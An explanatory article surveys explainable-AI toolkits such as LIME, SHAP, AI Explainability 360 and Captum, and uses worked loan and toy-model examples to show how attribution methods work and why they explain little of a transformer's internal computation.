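# Explainable AI libraries for shallow models and why they fall short for large neural networks

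## What were explainability libraries built to explain?

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning that tries to explain why a trained model returned a particular output. Most practitioners encounter it through software libraries such as LIME, SHAP, InterpretML, AI Explainability 360 and Alibi, which offer one or more explanation methods behind a common interface. Their interfaces suit a model that takes a row of named values and returns a number. The same methods work poorly on large language models, which take text and return more text using billions of learned numbers called parameters.

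### A loan decision

A tutorial in AI Explainability 360, a library first developed by IBM, uses anonymized records of homeowners who had applied for a line of credit against their house. FICO, a US credit-scoring company, released the records. Each has 23 columns from the applicant's credit report, including the number of accounts in good standing, the average age of the accounts in months and the share of the credit limit already in use. The model predicts one of two labels, "Bad" if the applicant fell at least 90 days behind on payments at some point in the first two years and "Good" if not. A lender can use the predicted probability of "Good" to approve or reject an application, and a rejected applicant will want to know which columns lowered that probability.

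US lenders must answer a version of that question. The CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, interprets the credit rules as requiring creditors to disclose the principal reasons for a denial, though the rules don't specify how many. In 2022, the bureau also issued a circular on denials based on complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the withdrawal does not amend the regulation.

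Each column is called a feature, or input variable, and the model's output for one row is a prediction. An attribution is a score for each feature that says how much it contributed to one output. Some models are simple enough that attributions can be calculated without a special method. The tutorial fits a logistic model that adds 36 weighted terms and an intercept to get $z$, then converts $z$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Most of the terms are simple conditions on one column. The applicant in row 8403 has accounts with an average age of 35 months and meets all four conditions on that column (at most 52, 61, 76 and 84 months), which together subtract 0.77 from $z$. Compared with an average of 100 months, which meets none of these conditions, the short credit history multiplies the odds of "Good" by about 0.46, not counting a smaller linear term in the same column.

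The 0.77 applies only to a comparison with the applicant who has 100 months. The same short history accounts for a difference of 0.43 when compared with someone who has an average of 55 months and already meets three of the four conditions. Every attribution depends on a comparison like this, and the values that stand in for "without this feature" are called a baseline.

The tutorial also fits a much cruder model, a single rule with two clauses. It predicts "Bad" if an external risk estimate is at most 75 and the applicant has at most 17 satisfactory accounts, or if the estimate is at most 72 and the applicant has more than 17. Row 8403 has an estimate of 57 and five satisfactory accounts. Anyone can check that the estimate alone is enough for a "Bad" prediction, since one of the clauses applies at 57 however many accounts the applicant has. On applicants held out for testing, the rule is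 right about 69.7% of the time and the logistic model about 72.6%.

### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

Both of these models are explainable by design, the term that *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) uses for transparent models whose reasons for a decision are directly accessible. A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is produced afterwards for a model that people cannot read. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper behind SHAP, states that "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." For more complex models, it proposes using a second, simpler model that approximates the original. Unlike a readable model, this approximation raises the problem of faithfulness, which is how well the explanation matches what the original model computes.

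Here, a shallow model is one with little or no layered structure, such as a linear model, a decision tree, or an ensemble that adds up the outputs of many trees. Some shallow models are still hard to read, and Lundberg and Lee count tree ensembles among the complex models, next to deep networks. For example, the model in Salesforce's *LIME for income prediction*, part of the documentation for the OmniXAI toolkit, has 300 trees, each up to five questions deep. A tree of that depth can have 32 end points, so the ensemble has up to 9,600, and a prediction adds up the values at one end point from each tree. Each tree is easy to follow on its own, but reading all 300 to answer a customer is impractical. Post-hoc methods are therefore useful here, even though the model has no layers.

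The trade-off between accuracy and readability is less clear than textbooks suggest. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (Hsieh, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version in which linear models and trees are easy to interpret but miss complex patterns, while deep networks predict well but are hard to interpret. On the loan data, the readable logistic model beat the neural network that the same tutorial trains for its other examples. One dataset hardly refutes the general claim, but the trade-off may be small or absent when the data has a few dozen meaningful columns. For language, no known readable model comes anywhere near a transformer's performance.

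Bodria and colleagues also distinguish local explanations from global ones. A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision, such as the refusal in row 8403. A global explanation describes the model's overall logic, which a bank's data scientist wants to understand before deploying the model. They also separate model-agnostic methods, which work on any model because they only send inputs and read outputs, from model-specific methods, which use the structure of one kind of model and are typically faster as a result. Tree SHAP, for example, works only on trees.

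### A table in, numbers out

A model-agnostic method needs very little from a model, and the toolkits agree closely on what that is. According to Seldon's *White-box and black-box models*, part of the documentation for Alibi, a black-box model is a function that takes a numerical array of data and returns a numerical array of predictions. (Elsewhere "black box" usually means a model too complicated for people to understand. Seldon means only that the explainer does not look inside.) In symbols, the toolkit wants

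$$f:\ \mathbb{R}^{n\times d}\rightarrow\mathbb{R}^{n\times k}$$

where $n$ is the number of rows, $d$ the number of features and $k$ the number of outputs per row, often one number or one probability per class. The function has to accept many rows at once, because the explainer will alter the original row in many ways and ask for a prediction each time.

The other toolkits require similar inputs and differ mainly in how they describe them. For tabular data, LIME takes the training data as a two-dimensional array, a list of column names and a function that converts arrays to class probabilities. SHAP passes the prediction function a matrix with one row per sample and one column per feature. InterpretML takes data and either a model or its prediction function. The R toolkit DALEX takes a function that returns one number per observation (*R/explain.R*). OmniXAI's prediction function takes a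 table and returns class probabilities or estimated values.

To measure what a feature contributes, a method has to estimate what the model would have predicted without it, but most models cannot accept a row with a missing value. SHAP therefore replaces the feature's value with values from a background dataset. For row 8403, it would keep the other columns, replace the 35 months with the account ages of other applicants, and average the resulting predictions. The background can be the whole training set in a small problem, or a single reference row or a summary of typical rows in a larger one. Substituting values this way is reasonable for loan applicants, since another person's account age is still an account age, although some of the combinations may describe nobody who exists.

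A neural network also fits the interface once the user wraps it. For models in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, Seldon describes a wrapper that converts the array into the format the network expects, runs the network, and converts the result back. Seldon also recommends switching off gradients (the derivatives that describe how small changes in one quantity affect another), because a black-box explainer doesn't use them. The wrapper is convenient, but it discards the network's activations, which are the internal values the network computes during a forward pass (one run from input to output). A large network computes millions of activations in a single pass, but the explainer receives only the final array.

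Explainability libraries usually convert data that isn't tabular into something like a table. LIME's class for recurrent networks, an older design for sequences, flattens data with a time dimension so that "value 1 at time 1" and "value 1 at time 2" become separate columns. Ten measurements taken monthly for 24 months become a row of 240 features. SHAP has functions for hiding parts of images and texts, and LIME divides images into patches that it can switch on and off. The libraries can therefore handle more than tables, but their methods still need a list of units that can be removed or replaced and an output that can be expressed as numbers.

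### What a transformer computes

The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current large language models. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that it handles as single units. It has a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 tokens or more, and stores an embedding for each token, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers learned in training. A sentence of twelve tokens enters the network as twelve vectors. Designers encode word order either by adding position information to these vectors or by building it into the attention step described below.

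Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes an update and adds it, so that every position carries a running sum of its embedding and everything the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. In most current models a layer makes two such additions at each position $t$:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(x))_t,\qquad x_t \leftarrow x_t + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(x_t))$$

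Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. From each normalised vector the model computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, all by multiplication with learned matrices. The match between the query at position $t$ and the key at position $j$ gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$a_{tj}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad o_t=\sum_{j\le t}a_{tj}v_j$$

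Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The output $o_t$ is a weighted average of the values at the positions so far. A layer computes many of these averages in parallel, in units called heads. A final matrix mixes the results, and the layer then adds them to the stream.

The softmax makes each token's weight depend on the scores of all the tokens. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third score rises to 2, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first token loses more than a third of its weight, although its own score did not change.

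The feed-forward layer, FFN in the formula, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that usually makes it several times longer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to bring it back to its original length. Large models keep most of their parameters in these matrices. Layer normalisation, LN, rescales a vector before each step:

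$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Many recent models use a variant that skips the mean.) The divisor depends on every entry of the vector, so a change to one entry alters the normalised value of all the others.

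After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by another matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 steps, and each step produces a new probability distribution that depends on the tokens already picked. Some transformers, such as BERT, do not generate text this way. They let every position attend to every other one, and developers often train them to return a single class label. From the outside, such a model is much more like the loan model because it makes one prediction per input, though its layers have the same parts as those of a transformer that generates text.

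### Which inputs mattered, and what the model computed

Someone who wants to understand a model's output can ask which inputs mattered or what computation produced it. For the logistic loan model, one list of 36 weighted terms answers both questions, because those terms are the computation. In a transformer, the two questions have different answers.

Explainability toolkits mostly explain how a prediction depends on the model's inputs. Seldon's *Introduction* to Alibi lists the questions its methods can answer: how a prediction changes with the features, which features matter for it to hold, what smallest change to them would produce a different prediction, and how much each one contributes. Alibi can also retrieve the training examples that a model treats as most similar to the case at hand, and AI Explainability 360 shows a loan officer earlier applicants who resemble the present one, but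 neither describes the steps by which the model reached its answer. Using a model's internals doesn't guarantee such a description either, since Tree SHAP uses the trees and still returns one score per input feature.

Researchers in transformer interpretability mostly study the model's computation. They record activations during a forward pass and try to work out what those activations represent. They also intervene by changing an activation partway through the pass and seeing how the output changes.

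When a language model completes "47 + 38 =" with "85", an attribution method that works well will give high scores to both numbers. These scores are correct but of little help in finding out whether the model adds the digits and carries the one or recalls the sum from its training data. A model-agnostic method could not distinguish the two even in principle. If one network calculated and another recalled, but both returned the same output for every possible input, the method would receive identical numbers from both. It would then return identical explanations, given the same settings and random draws.

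## Which toolkits exist, and what does each offer?

Explainability toolkits differ in how much of a model they use. LIME needs only the model's predictions, Tree SHAP uses the structure of the trees, gradient methods differentiate a network, and a few libraries can score the values inside a chosen layer. The best-known toolkits appeared between 2016 and 2022, and most of their makers designed them for tabular data or image classifiers.

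### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP each grew out of a single research paper. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, then at the University of Washington, introduced LIME in 2016 to help people decide whether to trust a classifier. It explains one prediction at a time by fitting a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour around that case, and it returns a short list of features with weights. LIME covers classifiers for text, tables and images, according to the project's description on Anaconda's package page (Anaconda, 2025).

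SHAP came mainly from Su-In Lee's lab at the same university and from Microsoft Research. It scores features with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total among its contributors. The library now contains several explainers, which take different inputs. KernelExplainer works on any model and takes a prediction function and background data. TreeExplainer takes the tree ensemble itself, which lets it calculate exact values quickly. DeepExplainer and GradientExplainer take a neural network and a set of background examples.

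GradientExplainer can also start partway through a network. In one example, SHAP is used to explain how the values entering the seventh layer of VGG16, an older image classifier, affect the probabilities of its two most likely labels. The resulting attributions show which of those values contributed to a label, but the explainer has no function for replacing them and running the rest of the network.

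For text, the user can pass SHAP a Hugging Face transformers pipeline, which bundles a model with the code that splits text into tokens. The documentation's example uses a sentiment classifier, a transformer that returns a single label, on the review "What a great movie! ...if you have no taste." SHAP gives each piece of the review a score for the label "POSITIVE".

### Collections for tabular models

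A user who wants several methods can install a collection instead. AI Explainability 360 is the broadest of those that began with tabular data. IBM Research released it in August 2019 with eight methods and soon added LIME and SHAP by wrapping their authors' code. Version 0.3.0 lists 19 methods that together cover tables, text, images and time series. Some train a readable model, such as a short set of rules. Others select representative examples from the data or look for small changes to an input that would alter the decision.

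*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) addresses the difficulty of choosing among so many methods by arranging them in a decision tree. The user chooses whether to explain the data or the model, and whether to explain one prediction or the model as a whole. In the paper's loan example, an officer who wants to check an approval would use ProtoDash, which finds similar applicants. A rejected applicant would use the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM), which looks for what would have to change. A footnote states the assumption that any text has already been converted to vectors before the user reaches the tree, but a transformer performs that conversion itself.

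IBM has also described how organisations used the toolkit. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022), in *AI Explainability 360*, report that the data science team of a large financial institution wanted answers to four questions:

- Which features matter most to the model in general?
- Which features drove one particular decision?
- What is the smallest change to the features that would alter it?
- Do similar inputs get the same decision?

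The toolkit had at least one method for each of the team's questions, but this is less impressive because the team had taken some of those questions from the toolkit.

In another of IBM's cases, the IT division of a large corporation used a language-processing model to sort customer complaints into a few hundred categories. The model was right almost 95% of the time, but staff distrusted it because nobody could explain its mistakes. Experts judged about 80% of CEM's explanations of misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier approach that resembled LIME. IBM doesn't say how many experts or explanations there were, and an explanation can sound reasonable without reflecting how the model reached its answer. The model also chose a single category from a fixed list, so we can learn little from this case about models that write text.

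Microsoft's InterpretML has a narrower range and focuses more on models that people can read. Harsha Nori, Samuel Jenkins, Paul Koch and Rich Caruana published it in 2019 for data scientists who work with tables. Its best-known model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, learns a curve for each feature and makes a prediction by adding the values of these curves, plus terms for some pairs of features. The user trains this model directly on the data. To explain an existing model, InterpretML also offers LIME, SHAP and plots of how the prediction changes with one feature.

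Alibi comes from Seldon, a company that sells software for running machine learning models in production. Its methods include SHAP, counterfactuals (altered inputs that get a different prediction) and anchors (rules under which the prediction nearly always stays the same). Most need only a prediction function, but integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, needs access to the network itself. Alibi accepts tables, images and text, though not every method works on all three.

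DALEX began as an R package by Przemysław Biecek. The user wraps a model and its data in an "explainer" object, and DALEX can then break down one prediction by feature or plot the model's average behaviour. Because the wrapper is the same for every model, an analyst can compare a linear model and a tree ensemble side by side.

ELI5, short for "Explain like I'm five", mostly displays what simple models have learned, such as the weights of a linear classifier. It also has a version of LIME for text.

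Google's What-If Tool is for people who would rather not write code. The user loads a model and a set of examples into a visual interface, edits an example and sees how the prediction changes. A bank could raise an applicant's listed income and check whether the decision changes. Google later built LIT, a related tool that focuses on language models and other systems that process text.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) describes a Java library, with Python bindings, for decision services, which are business systems that may combine written rules, decision trees and machine learning models to reach one decision. The library offers LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, and it can handle nested inputs, such as a customer profile that contains a list of transactions.

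A decision service may have no training data for LIME to use, so TrustyAI's version creates its own variations of the input. It draws new values from a normal distribution centred on the original value, with a standard deviation of 1% of that value. For an income of 50,000, about 95% of the variations would fall between 49,000 and 51,000. The explanation therefore describes how the decision behaves for inputs very close to this applicant's. Taken literally, the formula would never change a value of zero, which could be a problem for a feature such as the number of missed payments.

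### OmniXAI's wider range of data

Salesforce built OmniXAI to provide one interface for explaining models that use tables, images, text or time series. It is for data scientists and researchers who want to try several explanation methods with a few lines of code. The user passes in a model, the names of the methods to run, and a function that converts raw data into the model's inputs. An optional second function converts the outputs into a form such as class probabilities. OmniXAI can then show all the explanations on a dashboard.

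Salesforce's *Welcome to OmniXAI’s documentation!* includes a table of methods by data type. SHAP and counterfactuals cover all four types (tabular, image, text and time series), while LIME and integrated gradients cover all but time series. However, a method's requirements can vary by data type. OmniXAI's SHAP accepts any prediction function for tabular data, but it needs a PyTorch or TensorFlow network for images and a transformer for text, so the user has to provide much more of the model in those two cases.

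The table has two rows for methods that look inside a network. Feature maps display the activations of a layer, and feature visualization creates an input that strongly activates part of the network. Both work only on images. For text, OmniXAI's tutorials cover sentiment classification and question answering with the usual input-based explanations. There is also a "GPT explainer" for income prediction, but it uses the language model to help explain a tabular model.

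### Libraries for neural networks

Libraries built for neural networks usually take the network itself as input, so they can use its gradients and layers. iNNvestigate, which Maximilian Alber, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues published in 2018, collects methods for networks built with Keras, a popular interface to TensorFlow. Researchers use it mainly to study image classifiers. The user passes in the network and an image and gets back a heatmap of the pixels that mattered. Many of its methods work backwards from the output, layer by layer, applying a rule for each kind of layer.

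Facebook, now Meta, developed Captum to explain the outputs of PyTorch models. The user passes in a model, an input and the output to explain. Its methods include integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP, and they work on tables, images and text. Captum can also attribute an output to a layer or a single neuron, and return a layer's activations. Others have built on Captum. For example, tsCaptum adapts it to time series by grouping the data into chunks to reduce computation, according to *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026).

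Xplique, a TensorFlow library from a group of French research institutes and Brown University, is mainly for vision researchers. *Xplique A Deep Learning Explainability Toolbox* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 14 attribution methods for images, tables and time series, and two modules that work on a network's inner layers. One creates images that strongly activate a chosen neuron, channel or direction. The other tests concepts that a person chooses, such as stripes. It collects a layer's activations for pictures with and without stripes, finds the direction that separates the two groups, and measures how sensitive a prediction such as "zebra" is to that direction.

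This method is close to what researchers do with transformers, since it explains something the network represents and not just which pixels mattered. But a person still has to think of the concept first and collect examples of it, and the method tests only how much that concept matters to a class.

The toolkits compare as follows:

| Toolkit | Typical model | Input | Output | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
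| LIME | Any classifier | Table row, text or image | Weights for a few features | Prediction function |
| SHAP | Tree ensemble, though any model works | Table row, text or image | Score for each feature | Prediction function, or the model for faster methods |
| ELI5 | Linear model or trees | Table row or text | Weights, highlighted words | Usually the model |
| DALEX | Any model for tabular data | Table | Contributions and plots | Prediction function and data |
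| InterpretML | Explainable Boosting Machine | Table | Curves and scores | Training data, or a prediction function |
| AI Explainability 360 | Rule model or classifier | Table, text, image or time series | Rules, examples, scores or contrasts | Varies from data alone to a network's internals |
| Alibi | Classifier | Table row, text or image | Rules, counterfactuals or scores | Usually a prediction function |
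| TrustyAI | Decision service | Flat or nested record | Scores or counterfactuals | Prediction function |
| What-If Tool | Classifier or regression model | Mostly tables | Interactive charts | Predictions on edited examples |
| OmniXAI | Classifier | Table, text, image or time series | Scores, counterfactuals or plots | Prediction function or network |
| iNNvestigate | Image classifier in Keras | Image | Heatmap | Whole network |
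| Captum | Neural network in PyTorch | Table, text or image | Scores for inputs, layers or neurons | Whole network for most methods |
| Xplique | Image classifier in TensorFlow | Mostly images | Heatmaps, generated images, concept scores | Whole network for most methods |

### What the published comparisons measure

The makers of these toolkits have published comparisons of their own. The best known is in Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2020), in *AI Explainability 360*, which compares 14 toolkits in six columns. Three of the columns are for directly interpretable models, local post-hoc methods and global post-hoc methods. The other three are less familiar:

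- Data explanations describe a dataset without reference to any model.
- Self-explaining models return a reason along with each prediction, even if the model as a whole is hard to read.
- Metrics measure the quality of an explanation.

AI Explainability 360 is the only toolkit with a tick in all six columns of the table. An R package called modelStudio is next with four, and Captum, iNNvestigate and Alibi have one each. A toolkit gets a tick in a column whether it has one method of that kind or twenty, so toolkits with many kinds of method do best, and IBM had designed its toolkit for variety. An earlier version of the table, from 2019, was even more favourable to IBM because three of its six columns had no tick for any of the other eight toolkits.

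The ranking is very different in OmniXAI's comparison, which covers seven toolkits and has 25 rows, each for one method on one type of data. OmniXAI has all 25, Alibi and Captum have ten each, InterpretML has six, IBM's AI Explainability 360 has five, ELI5 has four and explainX has three. Alibi rises from joint last in IBM's table to joint second, while AI Explainability 360 drops from first to fifth. Most of the difference comes from which methods the table lists. It leaves out methods for choosing representative examples, which are one of the main things AI Explainability 360 offers. It also leaves out anchors, although Alibi has them.

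Both tables are useful for checking whether a toolkit has a certain kind of method, but they are of little use for ranking toolkits because each table's maker chose categories that its own product fully covers.

Later comparisons by other researchers use different categories. *TSInterpret* (2022) compares toolkits by the software they work with, the data type, the task, whether their methods are model-agnostic, and the form of the explanation. The 2026 review of time-series frameworks adds scores for maintenance, documentation and contact with users. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) instead compares tools by the questions they can answer, such as "Which training instances most influenced a specific prediction?"

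The tables by IBM, Salesforce and *TSInterpret* have no column for access to activations or for interventions. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model represents which country a text is about by layer 20. To test this, they could record the vector at one position in that layer, replace it with the vector from a text about a different country, and run the remaining layers. If the model then names the other country's capital, the vector probably carried that information. The ability to run such tests matters a great deal for transformers, but the tables don't show which toolkits have it.

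The closest existing categories also don't distinguish tools that let users change a model's internals from tools that only use them. IBM divides its post-hoc explainers into "black-box" and "white-box", and the white-box ones generally need internals such as the loss function, which measures the model's error during training. CEM is white-box in this sense because it uses the network to search for a changed input, but it doesn't let the user change a layer. A library built for interventions would get the same label. *TSInterpret*'s "model-specific" category is even broader, since it also includes methods that work only on trees.

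This omission was reasonable in 2019. The toolkits mostly served people with tabular models, and TransformerLens and NNsight, two libraries that researchers use to read and change a transformer's activations, did not exist yet. The omission is harder to excuse in the 2025 comparison, which covers AI Explainability 360, Alibi, Captum and commercial services such as the automated model builder DataRobot, but not TransformerLens or NNsight.

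IBM's and Salesforce's tables also don't show how much compute a method needs or how long an output it can explain. A method that needs a thousand predictions gets the same tick as one that needs a single forward pass, and a toolkit that explains one label gets the same tick for text as one that can explain a paragraph. These omissions matter little when the model is a small classifier.

### Which projects are still active

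LIME, one of the two original libraries, had its last release on June 26, 2020, according to piwheels' *lime*, a page that lists the package's versions. The method is still widely used, partly because other toolkits include it, but the library had no new releases while large language models became common.

SHAP is still being developed, with version 0.54.1 released in October 2026 after releases in March and May. Most of the recent work has little to do with language models, though. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) mainly describe tree models, plots, bug fixes and how the package is built. From December 2023 to May 2026, only one entry names text generation, a May 2024 fix for the language model Falcon. The highlights of the 0.53.0 preview include support for a new version of Python and for explaining some additional tree models on GPUs.

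The LF AI & Data Foundation, an independent host of open-source projects, accepted AI Explainability 360 as an incubator project in September 2020. When the software index Ecosyste.ms checked in October 2024, the toolkit's code had last changed on July 16, a gap too short to show whether development had stopped. The installation instructions are clearly out of date, though. They call for Python 3.6 to run the toolkit's SHAP explainer and Python 3.10 to run LIME, so a user can't have both in one environment. Python's developers stopped supporting version 3.6 in 2021. SHAP has required Python 3.11 or later since version 0.50.0, so anyone who follows the instructions gets an old version of SHAP.

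Several of these projects have licences that permit commercial use. SHAP (Lundberg, *shap 0.51.0*, 2026) and Xplique (Fel and colleagues) use the MIT licence, LIME and Captum (Anaconda, *captum*, 2026) use versions of the BSD licence, and AI Explainability 360 uses Apache 2.0. In January 2024, Seldon moved Alibi to the more restrictive Business Source License 1.1, which does not allow free commercial use in production.

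Captum has adapted the most to language models. Version 0.7.0, released in December 2023, added tools for measuring how parts of a prompt affect a model's response. Users can choose which parts count as features and what should replace them. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, version 0.8.0 improved these tools and added ways to estimate which training examples influenced a prediction. In February 2026, the developers removed Captum Insights, an older visual interface. The additions for language models are still attribution methods, which score parts of the prompt or training examples, so studying the model's intermediate steps requires other tools.

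## How do the main methods work, and what do they assume?

LIME and SHAP both explain a prediction by removing features, running the model again and turning the changes in its output into one score per feature. A model small enough to work out by hand shows where they differ. Take

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=x_1x_2+x_3$$

at the input (1, 1, 1), where the output is 2, and let removing a feature mean setting it to 0. The first two features matter only in combination. Each adds 1 to the output if the other is present and nothing if it is absent.

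### LIME

LIME can explain a prediction in terms of features a person can recognise, rather than the numbers the model receives. It first represents the input as a row of ones, each standing for one of these features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses the words of a text or the patches of an image. For tables, the library by default divides each numeric column into quartiles, and a one means that a value falls in the same quartile as the original input's.

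LIME then switches some of the ones to zeros at random, converts the result back into an input that the model accepts (a review without certain words, say, or a photo with some patches greyed out) and records the prediction. It does this several thousand times. Each altered input $z$ gets a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original input $x$:

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

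The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls. Finally, LIME fits a linear model $g$ to the recorded predictions by minimising the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

where $z'$ is the row of ones and zeros behind $z$. To keep the explanation short, it first picks at most $K$ features with Lasso, a kind of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fits the linear model to those features alone. The coefficients are the explanation.

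The toy model has only eight combinations of ones and zeros, so we can use all of them instead of a random sample. With ordinary straight-line distance, the fit gives these results:

| Width $\sigma$ | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Score for $x_3$ | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | −0.96 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 | −0.53 | 1.93 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | −0.25 | 1.75 |

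All of these rows are valid. A narrow kernel mostly measures the effect of removing a single feature, while a wide one also counts cases where other features are removed too. But the method gives no reason to prefer one width over another, and the score for $x_1$ nearly doubles between the last row and the first.

LIME can still be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", none of which relates to religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which its accuracy on similar posts did not reveal. The explanation worked because the classifier used single words, which a person could judge.

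The same paper describes two cases where the method fails. If a model labels sepia photos as "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the colour belongs to the whole image. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear $g$ will match it well. LIME can measure how well $g$ fits the altered inputs, so a user can detect a poor match.

Explanations can also change when the input barely changes. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) reviews experiments in which methods that alter the input gave less consistent explanations for nearly identical inputs than methods that use gradients. Methods that rely on random sampling can give different explanations for the same input from one run to the next.

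### Shapley values

SHAP replaces LIME's adjustable weights with a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. In this rule, players join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the total. These amounts depend on the order of arrival, so Shapley averaged them over every possible order.

In an explanation, the features are the players and the output is the payoff. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the features in a coalition $S$ keep their values and the rest take baseline values. With $n$ features in a set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

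$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what feature $i$ adds to the coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

The toy model has six orders. The feature $x_1$ adds 1 if $x_2$ has already arrived, which happens in three of them, so its Shapley value is 1/2. By symmetry, $x_2$ also gets 1/2. The third feature adds 1 in every order and gets 1. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write the formula out for three players, and it gives the same answer for $x_1$:

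$$\phi_1=\tfrac13(2-1)+\tfrac16(1-0)+\tfrac16(1-1)+\tfrac13(0-0)=\tfrac12$$

The three scores sum to 2, the model's output. LIME's scores and constant summed to 1.75 with a very wide kernel.

Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley values by listing properties that an explanation ought to have. They consider only additive explanations, which write the output as a constant $\phi_0$ plus one term for each feature that is present, and they require the following:

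- Local accuracy means that the constant and the scores add up to the output for the input in question, so $f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i$.
- Missingness means that a feature already absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, its score does not fall.

Once the user has decided what "absent" means, only Shapley values have all three properties.

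The Saabas method, an older way to explain the predictions of trees, lacks consistency. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, give the example of a tree that predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average prediction is 20, which leaves 60 points to explain for a patient with both. The Saabas method follows the patient down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average prediction at its split. This tree splits on fever first, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40.

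If a cough now adds 10 points with or without a fever, the new tree splits on cough first, and the Saabas method gives cough 25 and fever 40. Cough's score has dropped from 40 to 25 even though it matters more than before. The Shapley values reflect the increase, with cough rising from 30 to 35 while fever stays at 30.

Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. An even split was the most common answer. This is some evidence that Shapley values match people's sense of fair credit. But the participants could see the tree, and the study didn't test whether someone who sees only "fever 30, cough 30" would realise that either symptom alone gives a risk of 0.

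### An even split hides the interaction

The toy model has the same problem. Compare it with a model that has no interaction at all:

$$h(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+x_3$$

At (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of 0, this model also has Shapley values of 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Removing $x_1$ lowers $h$ by its score of 1/2, from 2 to 1.5, but lowers $f$ from 2 to 1. Removing $x_2$ as well lowers $h$ to 1 and leaves $f$ at 1. In $f$, the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ each average an effect of 1 when the other feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and a reader can't recover the product from these averages.

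*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that multiplies all its features, where the features are independent and average 0. Shapley values give every feature an equal share of the output, whatever its value. For example, if the model has two features with the values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature scores 1/2.

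*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), by SHAP's developers, acknowledges that one number per feature can't directly represent an interaction, and proposes a table with a score for every pair of features. For the toy model, these SHAP interaction values correctly assign 1 to the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 0 to each feature alone. But a table for 23 columns has 253 pairs, and it still can't show a three-way interaction. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), each pair gets 1/2 and each feature gets −1/6 on its own, although no feature or pair has any effect without the rest.

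A more basic objection is that Shapley values may measure the wrong thing. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs models for which exact Shapley values give a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant one a non-zero score. A feature is "relevant" here, roughly, if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. Someone who wants average contributions can reject that definition, but the examples are still a reason not to assume that a feature with a score of zero played no part in the decision.

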